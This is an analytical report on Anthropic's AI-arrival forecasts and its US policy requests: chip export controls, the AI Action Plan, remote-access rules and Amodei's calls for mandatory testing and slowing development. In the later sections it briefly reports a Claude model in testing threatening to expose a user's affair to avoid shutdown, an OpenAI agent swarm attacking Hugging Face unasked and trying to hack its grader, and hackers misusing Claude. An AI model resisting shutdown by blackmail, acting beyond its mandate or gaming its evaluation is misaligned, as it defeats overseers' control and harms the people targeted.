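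The electricity target rests on a forecast about spending. Companies could build five-gigawatt clusters in 2027, train models on them and still fall short of powerful AI. Someone could also find a much cheaper method and build powerful AI without clusters that large. So if powerful AI didn't arrive by the forecast date, that wouldn't show the gigawatts were unnecessary, although investors who had lost faith in powerful AI would probably pay for fewer of them.

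The requests on testing, security and statistics depended more on lead time than on the exact year powerful AI would arrive. A survey is most useful if it starts well before the change it is meant to measure, and testers improve with practice on weaker models. An official who saw even a small chance of powerful AI by 2029 had reason to start all three in 2025, while one who expected it in 2035 could have waited a few years but would have gained little.

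### How did OpenAI and Google use timelines?

OpenAI and Google both sent their submissions on 13 March, a week after Anthropic, and neither gave a year for AGI. OpenAI wrote that America's AI sector "approaches" it. The only future year in OpenAI's argument is 2030, the year by which it said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States. It described the pace of AI through rates of change, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every 12 months and that computers now take one or two years to beat humans on a new benchmark, down from 20. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" in passing. On energy, Google cited a projection that AI data centers would need nearly 40 gigawatts more worldwide in 2026 than in 2024,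 while Anthropic's figure of 50 gigawatts was for the United States alone.

Transformer was scathing about OpenAI's letter, arguing that nobody could tell from it what the company's leaders really expected in the next couple of years. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a date, and so risking being wrong in public, instead of using a word like "approaches", which sets no deadline.

Still, the two rivals managed to make many of the same requests without a date. All three companies wanted faster permits for energy projects, more AI in government and a federal capacity to evaluate frontier models. Google also wanted proper resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, as did most of the submissions that Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, compared. OpenAI even suggested extending the controls to chips "required for large-scale inference and RL training", a fair description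 of the H20, which it did not name. (Inference means running a trained model, and RL is reinforcement learning.)

The three companies' requests also differed. OpenAI wanted to move more countries into the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, and Google feared that the rule would disproportionately burden American cloud companies. Both asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, a request Anthropic's letter did not make. Both also wanted cooperation on testing to remain voluntary, while Anthropic accepted that the government might one day have to make testing compulsory. Of the three, only Anthropic set a deadline for new power supply.

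### What did the White House take up?

The administration published its plan on 23 July 2025. It carried the names of OSTP director Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) addresses most of the non-chip topics in Anthropic's letter, usually with the same aims but weaker commitments.

The plan came closest to Anthropic's requests on testing. The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the Washington law firm Steptoe, the administration disliked the phrase "AI safety", which does not occur in the plan. But the White House gave CAISI much the same work Anthropic had described. The center was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with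 their developers, and federal agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers and keep the tests up to date. CAISI would also examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which Anthropic had not requested. The plan does not require companies to submit their models, even on the condition Anthropic had proposed. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluations but said the plan's value would depend on how the government carried it out.

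The plan adopted less of what Anthropic had asked for on laboratory security. The White House told the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies to help AI developers protect their work against hackers and insiders. It also made intelligence on foreign frontier projects a priority, as Anthropic had asked. But the new technical standards for high-security data centers appear in a section on military and intelligence use, while Anthropic had wanted standards for the clusters that train and run commercial models. The plan also sets up a center for sharing information about AI threats, but mainly for the operators of critical infrastructure. It does not include faster security clearances for company staff.

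The White House accepted Anthropic's approach to expanding the electricity supply but left out its gigawatt target and set no deadline. It recommended exempting routine data center work from lengthy environmental reviews, opening federal land to data centers and their power plants, upgrading power lines, and connecting new sources of reliable power as fast as possible.

The White House's recommendations on federal use are nearly as ambitious as Anthropic's. Agencies were to provide frontier language models and training, as far as practicable, to every employee who could benefit from them. The Pentagon would list tasks to automate and move them permanently to AI once the automation worked. The White House also asked the statistical agencies to study AI's effect on jobs using data they already collected, whereas Anthropic had wanted new survey questions. It added a research hub in the Department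 of Labor, which would plan for several possible levels of AI impact, and money to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. It did not call for a study of the tax base.

On the day the plan was published, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its March letter. The recommendations do resemble the letter, but OpenAI, Google and others had asked for much the same, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Anthropic also described the overlap generously. It credited the plan with directing the White House budget office to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles", a phrase from its own letter. The closest item in the plan is a set of procurement tools that the General Services Administration would manage in coordination with the budget office.

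Anthropic also welcomed plans that it had not proposed in March, such as research into how AI models work internally and how people can keep control of them. It wanted more on transparency, meaning public reports by leading developers on their safety tests. It shared the administration's worry about a patchwork of state laws but still opposed a ban on such laws as long as Congress failed to act.

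### Did the plan accept a date?

The White House's plan did not adopt Anthropic's date. It said that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", mentioning cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That wording fits 2030 as well as 2027, and the dangers it describes could arise well before any model meets Anthropic's definition of powerful AI. Elsewhere, the plan gives AI's "early stage" as a reason not to smother it in bureaucracy. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, observed that the plan focuses more on near-term actions than on a long-term vision. The plan's urgency comes from the race with China, and a country can be behind in that race at any level of AI ability.

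The two documents also differ on what holds America back. In Anthropic's letter, the decisive event is the arrival of much more capable models. The White House thought the main obstacle was slow adoption, especially in large organizations, and not necessarily a lack of models or tools. A government that holds this view has little need to know when powerful AI will arrive. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Sam Howell read the plan's section on workers similarly, contrasting the Biden administration's focus on the skills needed to build advanced models with Trump's focus on the skills needed to use them.

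Most of what the White House took up was therefore compatible with any of the three dates in the table. The 50-gigawatt target, which did depend on the date, disappeared. By July, Anthropic was less specific about timing, writing that powerful AI systems "are going to be developed in the coming years". Its longest objection was to the administration's recent decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again.

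## What became of Anthropic's export-control requests?

The H20 decision in July 2025 was the second time in about two months that the administration went against Anthropic's advice on chips. The first concerned the Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era system of tiers and caps, which Anthropic wanted the government to keep. The rule's compliance date was 15 May 2025.

### The Diffusion Rule and Nvidia's "tall tales"

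Anthropic sent the Commerce Department its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 29 April. The company repeated its March requests on smuggling and enforcement. It also asked the department to keep the rule in force, with the same deadline, during any revision, and to loosen it somewhat by letting middle-tier countries with secure data centers buy more chips.

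The forecast was Anthropic's main argument against a pause. Anthropic wrote that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips ahead of the deadline and that powerful AI "could be only 18-36 months away", or between late October 2026 and late April 2028. It added that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". The comment repeats the four-part definition of powerful AI from the March letter, but a footnote describes it only as a "major advancement beyond today's AI model capabilities". Systems much less capable than a Nobel Prize winner could meet that description.

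Anthropic expected the rule to become more valuable over time, because American chips would improve while China stayed at the rule's technology threshold. By 2027, it wrote, a country limited to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. At the rate of improvement Anthropic cited, a doubling every two years, a tenfold gap would take between six and seven years to develop. The estimate therefore assumes a country limited to chips from about 2020 whose own chipmakers make no progress. Anthropic's table shows some progress, since Huawei's 910C does a third more computation per watt than Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

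The next day, Anthropic wrote in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia responded on 1 May. In a statement that Fortune reported, a spokesperson said American firms should focus on innovation rather than tell "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics being smuggled this way.

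Smugglers had in fact used a fake pregnancy and live lobsters to hide chips, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters*. But these cases are poor examples of how AI chips reach China. According to the sources in Anthropic's comment, the woman with the fake pregnancy was carrying more than 200 Intel processors, and only the lobster shipment contained Nvidia chips. Another case Anthropic cited involved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. Anthropic had a much better example in a Singapore case, which Nvidia's statement didn't address. Prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips.

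On 13 May, two days before the deadline, Commerce withdrew the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told his officers not to enforce it, and the department promised a replacement.

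The administration did not reject the aim of keeping chips from China. On the same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. Some of the rule's opponents in industry took a similar position. Oracle (2025), which sells cloud computing, called the rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable" but said American industry did not oppose greater export controls on AI chips.

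### The H20, banned in April and allowed in July

Anthropic had more success with Nvidia's H20 chip, for a few months. In April 2025 the administration imposed a licence requirement that stopped sales to China. Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s there in 2024, for $12 billion, and Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million before the ban, according to press reports that Anthropic cited. H20 sales alone could have given China the millions of chips that Amodei thought powerful AI would require, though an H20 is weaker than an H100.

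When the administration reversed the ban in July, Anthropic gave a technical reason for restoring it. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each word of an answer, so its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads, limits how fast it can generate text. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. Bandwidth had become more important because the newest reasoning models gave better answers when they generated more text while working on a problem. This argument applies to existing models, so it doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. Anthropic also predicted that selling chips would not stop the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance.

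### Chhabra's testimony and the H200 decision

On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, then Anthropic's head of national security, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) gave the firmest version of the forecast, though it did not mention 2026 or 2027: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." Chhabra most wanted senators to remember that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

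The word "controllable" matters because Chhabra thought China was ahead or strong in most other respects. It had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and produced far more science and engineering graduates. Washington can do little about either. But he said the best American chip designs were about four times as capable as China's best, and that production was probably around a hundred times larger.

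Chhabra also gave a reason for one of Amodei's least developed claims, that China could take the lead if both countries had powerful AI. He said China might be better placed to turn AI into military strength because its manufacturing and defence industry was more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times larger.

He praised the administration for refusing to sell China Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's newer generation, and urged it to withhold H200-class chips too. He argued that if AI kept progressing at its current rate, relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He also asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and on the remote use of American chips and models. Anthropic had already cut off majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide, which he said was bad for its near-term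 profits.

Later that month Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed on 15 January 2026. Commerce would now consider each export application individually instead of presuming it would refuse. Exports could not reduce supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped for use in the United States. Independent testers in America had to check the chips, which were subject to a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the country.

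Five days later, in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called the sales a big mistake and said they were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Companies mostly use chips like the H200 for commercial work, so the comparison is plausible only if the chips could soon produce something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal. It therefore relies on the forecast, even though Amodei didn't mention a date in that sentence. Kessler gave the official defence of the policy that month, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and the policy stayed in place.

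### Why sell chips to a rival?

David Sacks and Nvidia argued that selling American chips keeps other countries, including China, dependent on American technology and denies Huawei a market. The dependence comes partly from software, since programmers who have written for Nvidia's chips must redo some of that work to use Huawei's. Each new program makes switching harder. Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule gives this some support by citing a report that DeepSeek thought a viable Chinese alternative was years away.

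A ban removes that dependence because Chinese companies then have to use domestic chips. Their engineers improve the software, and Huawei earns money to spend on better designs. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. Other countries may also turn to Huawei if Washington caps their purchases. Even if Chinese companies could buy the H200, their American rivals would still have better chips, because the H200 is a generation older than Blackwell.

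Selling an H200 to China takes business from Huawei only if Huawei makes more chips than it can sell. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, the sale adds to China's total computing power and Huawei loses nothing. The evidence from 2025 suggests that Huawei was selling all it could make. Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department made the policy, had testified that Huawei struggled to produce enough chips. American chips could even help Huawei abroad, because China could use Nvidia's chips at home and export more of Huawei's. The case for selling gets stronger as Huawei's production grows.

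The two sides' disagreement about Huawei's growth is over timing. Amodei had conceded that Nvidia's point holds over 10 to 15 years, but he expected powerful AI to settle the matter before then.

Supporters of selling chips to China say that sales will make it dependent on American technology. They assume that Chinese companies will keep buying American chips if they can. Chhabra disagreed, telling the senators that the only "addiction" Beijing would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. He expected China to use American chips only until it could replace them. If he is right, sales will not create lasting dependence, whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2040.

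Exports to the rest of the world are much less disputed. Chhabra supported the administration's effort to spread American AI abroad, as long as it included American models, chips and data centers and did not supply Chinese companies.

### Anthropic's 2028 paper

Anthropic published *2028*, its paper on competition with China, on 14 May 2026. The Decoder noted in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* that Trump was in China at the time and Congress was debating chip controls. In the paper, Anthropic expected "transformative AI systems to have arrived" by 2028. It mostly used "transformative" where it had earlier written "powerful", but it still described these systems as a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

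The two scenarios resemble the unipolar and bipolar worlds of Amodei's DeepSeek essay. In the first, Washington tightens its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic treats this small American lead as a possible defeat because China makes up for it by using AI faster in its economy and army, while Huawei and Alibaba win customers in poorer countries with cheap models that are good enough.

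To reach the first scenario, Anthropic asked the government to do three things:

- stop chip smuggling and remote access through foreign data centers, and close gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment;
- restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for instance by making clear that it is illegal;
- continue promoting exports of American AI, which was already White House policy.

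Anthropic was more cautious about the value of coming first in the paper than in its 2025 comment. It said the word "race" could wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. It still hoped for a durable lead, partly because AI helps build better AI, as Amodei had argued in 2025, and partly because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods.

Anthropic also addressed the objection that export controls speed up China's own chip industry. It pointed out that Beijing had launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and said Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The early programmes are good evidence that Beijing wanted independence anyway, but the controls may still have affected Chinese companies, which had less reason to buy from Huawei while they could get Nvidia's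 best chips.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He asked why the date had moved from 2026–2027 to 2028 and complained that AGI had been two years away for as long as he had worked in the field. It is less clear than he suggests that Anthropic postponed its forecast, because a system that arrives in 2027 will also have arrived by 2028. But the new wording gives Anthropic more time before anyone can call the forecast wrong.

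Ding's more important objection is that inventing a technology and gaining power from it are different events. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly by improving communication, transport and logistics. If AI needs ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of the controls matter more, even if Anthropic is right about when powerful AI will arrive. Those drawbacks include a stronger Chinese chip industry and supply chains that future controls can't reach. He also doubted that China would adopt AI faster than America, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

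Ding conceded that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it can improve itself. Cyberattacks are probably the clearest exception to the historical pattern he describes, because an intelligence agency can use a new model without reorganizing an army. Chhabra had described a September 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The campaign supports Anthropic's argument about speed, but a ban on chip sales would not have stopped it, because the hackers were using an American company's model.

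### How many H200s reached China?

Very few H200s reached China in the first six months under the new policy. In July, Li (2026) reported that more Chinese companies had American licences but that deliveries were still negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

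Beijing was now the main obstacle. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100 by the measure Commerce uses for its controls, so the chips in Hong Kong were equal to about a sixth of the 3.6 million H100s implied by ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power available to leading Chinese developers.

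On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Licensed sales to Chinese customers of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, had brought in $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent of its revenue, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the chips even before then, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

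Beijing kept most of the chips out, which weakened the argument that sales would keep China dependent. Anthropic's prediction that sales would not change China's pursuit of self-reliance has held up so far, but the company's warning about the harm H200s would do remains untested because so few arrived. Beijing's choice also fits poorly with the idea that both governments are racing towards a deadline in 2027. A government that expected powerful AI within a year or so would probably have taken 600,000 good chips, unless it thought its companies could get enough computing power another way, such as by renting it abroad.

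### The rule on rented chips, and Anthropic's allies in Congress

Anthropic got much of what it wanted on rented chips. The Commerce Department released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

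The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that report their shipments. This roughly matches Anthropic's request for closer checks on countries with a high risk of smuggling. But the rule formally abolishes the worldwide tiers and caps that Anthropic had wanted to keep. It came eighteen months after Commerce promised to replace the Diffusion Rule, and Anthropic had said powerful AI might arrive in as little as eighteen months.

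The government seems to have been divided over the rule. BIS (2026) announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. A company challenging the rule in court could use this history to argue that Commerce lacks that authority.

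Some members of Congress had wanted stricter controls for much longer. While the administration was preparing a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote to ask it to keep the provisions that encouraged companies to train frontier models mostly in the United States, and to impose strict security requirements on data centers abroad. Anthropic had praised the rule for similar reasons. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation before Anthropic published its 2028 paper. Even so, the Remote Access Security Act was still only a proposal in November 2026, and the changes to chip policy came from the administration.

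In December 2026, H200 sales were still possible under the January rule, though Nvidia was not shipping any. Commerce is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Beijing has promised unspecified countermeasures. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips. If she is right, strict controls cost Nvidia very little while demand exceeds supply, and their main remaining drawback is that they help Huawei.

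## What else did Anthropic ask the government to prepare for, and how did its requests grow?

Anthropic wanted chip controls to slow China down. From May 2025 on, in an interview, an op-ed and four essays, Amodei also asked Washington to prepare for what American companies, including his own, were about to build. Until early 2026 he asked mainly for information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he also asked for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models, and by the end of November he wanted that power to cover training as well.

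| Document | Timing claim | Main risks named | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with Axios, May 2025 | Heavy job losses within one to five years | Unemployment of 10–20 percent | Public warnings, perhaps a tax on AI revenue |
| New York Times op-ed, June 2025 | AI could change the world fundamentally within two years | Models that resist their users, cyberattacks, weapons | A federal transparency standard |
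| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Powerful AI possibly one to two years away, possibly much further | Loss of control, biological weapons, autocracy, the power of AI companies | Transparency laws first |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Powerful AI likely if scaling continues for a year or two | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Mandatory tests and a power to block release |
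| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | AI agents able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | Uncontrolled swarms of agents, AI that speeds up AI research | Embedded evaluators and coordinated slowing |
| Part 2, November 2026 | AI may be able to build its own successors "in the near future" | AI development that no human follows | A power to block training, and a 60–90 day wait |

### The warning about office jobs

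In March 2025, Anthropic asked only for better statistics on AI and work. On 28 May, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That would put roughly 17 to 34 million Americans out of work, compared with about 7 million at the time. He also suggested a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model to the government for redistribution, and said this was not in his own economic interest.

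The percentages were Amodei's own estimate, and he didn't show how he had reached them. The jobs warning could come true even if powerful AI did not arrive on time, because a system could take over much of a junior analyst's work without coming near the ability of a Nobel Prize winner, and the five years ran until 2030. Even if powerful AI did arrive on time, the warning could still prove wrong, for instance because companies adopted the technology slowly.

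By June 2026, Amodei had a longer list of measures, and Anthropic published a policy framework on job displacement to go with it. Better statistics were still first on the list, followed by ways to slow job losses: tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, help matching workers to jobs, and wage insurance, which replaces some or all of the lost pay when people have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he thought a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. Taxes on the relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for it.

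Economists often object that people found new jobs when earlier technologies destroyed old ones. Amodei replied that AI may be different because it substitutes for human thinking in general and is changing the economy faster. He called lasting job loss a "decent possibility", which is much weaker than the figures in the Axios interview suggest. His proposals fit that uncertainty fairly well, since the most expensive one would start only if the damage proved large and permanent. He conceded that incentives to keep people employed would make markets less efficient, but expected productivity gains from AI to make up for this.

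### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state rules that might make it harder to compete with China. Amodei said he sympathized with that aim, but in a New York Times op-ed on 5 June he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that anything could happen in ten.

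This argument depended largely on powerful AI arriving soon. If the forecast was right, a ban until 2035 would cover the arrival of powerful AI and several years after it, whereas if powerful AI came in 2035, the ban would expire at about the right time. Amodei's other objection, that a ban without a federal law would leave the country with no state or federal rules, didn't depend on a date. He also cited a test from a few weeks earlier in which Anthropic's newest Claude model had threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down.

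Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most powerful models would have to adopt policies for testing them, and publish those policies on their websites together with their plans for reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they would also have to explain what they had done about the test results. He wrote that such a standard could then supersede state laws. It would not have let officials stop a release if they found a company's plans or explanation inadequate.

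On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Amodei wanted this outcome, but the vote is weak evidence that senators believed his forecast. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the amendment, was worried about children's safety online and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Republican governors had defended their states' right to legislate. Congress did not pass the federal transparency standard either, and Anthropic turned to supporting state laws such as California's SB 53.

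### Why did Amodei start with transparency?

The gap between the danger described and the action requested was widest in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* warns of attacks that could kill millions of people and of AI-enabled authoritarianism, which Amodei wrote "terrifies me". It also lists AI companies, including his own, as a danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his argument that they control large datacenters, know best how to use the models, and can influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Yet he still thought "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026).

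In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei should have asked for more in an essay about dangers this serious. He thought Amodei was telling readers to take the risk of extinction seriously, but not so seriously that they demanded major sacrifices. Amodei had used his essay to criticize some of the people who worried about AI in 2023 and 2024 for calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

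Amodei explained his caution more fully in June. One reason was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless duties and missed the real dangers. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had made this mistake with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei wrote that if a company fixes its requirements in advance, those that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of its compliance work. A company can change its own policy much more easily than Congress can amend a law. Transparency would meanwhile produce the evidence needed to write better rules.

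The other reason was political. AI products looked no more important to most policymakers than a new consumer app, so it was hard to persuade them to do much. Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data on jobs were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". In saying so, he partly conceded Mowshowitz's point. Someone who read only the January essay could have concluded that Amodei thought transparency was the right measure for the danger, when he also thought it was the most he could get.

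### Mandatory tests and a power to block release

The June essay puts powerful AI within reach if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which means some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is a few months later than the January essay's earliest date, and up to about half a year later than the start of the range in the March 2025 letter. The forecast had therefore moved slightly later. Amodei cited new evidence as his reason for going beyond transparency.

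That evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that Amodei said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He said models of its class could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. This matches what Anthropic had told OSTP in March 2025, that Congress should make tests compulsory if evidence of critical risks appeared. But Mythos was evidence mainly about hacking. Amodei still relied on a forecast for biological risks, which he wrote "may soon follow", and for serious risks from AI acting on its own, which he wrote might not be far behind.

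He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his model. Any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute would undergo tests by a qualified third party in four areas:

- cybersecurity;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research that could accelerate the other three.

If the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block the model or have it withdrawn. A public agency could do the testing, or the government could authorize and inspect private organizations to do it. Companies would also have to report serious incidents promptly and protect their model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy a model. Anthropic set this out in a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold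 War playbook*, the framework also proposes investing in society's ability to withstand attacks.

The compute threshold is easy to apply because a company knows how much computation it has used. But as training methods improve, a model of a given ability needs less computation, so a fixed threshold would gradually exempt models as dangerous as those it first covered, unless an agency kept lowering it.

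Amodei worried more that drug regulators would delay treatments discovered with AI than that they would approve bad ones, since a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system. He wanted regulators to decide in advance when AI simulations could replace some animal tests or reduce the number of patients in a trial. On civil liberties, he asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to the government's bulk purchases of Americans' data from private companies. He also wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries.

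Amodei wrote that some later danger might require stronger measures than these if AI came to resemble nuclear weapons material more than aircraft. He advised against getting "ahead of ourselves", but three months later he asked for companies to slow down.

### Why slow down in September?

Others shared the idea. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for joining the call.

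The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic figures cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80 percent of the company's code. These figures show that AI does much of the work, but they don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

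Amodei's second reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that can carry out long tasks on a computer) attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but in September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be between March and September 2027, within the period when Anthropic had said powerful AI could arrive.

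The incident is good evidence that developers could not fully control the agents they already had. How soon such agents could do enormous damage is again a forecast. Amodei's case depended on both, because a misbehaving swarm that stayed as weak as the one in July would justify better security at AI companies, but hardly a slowdown of the whole industry.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the best time to slow down is after models become worth studying and before they become too dangerous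 to study safely.

His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Six researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, have had such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

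### Five principles for a federal law

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that it was "now time to take further steps" and outlined a federal law for frontier companies based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test and audit the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
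3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee and verify that safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes.
4. A company has to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
5. The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability if safety and security have not improved to match.

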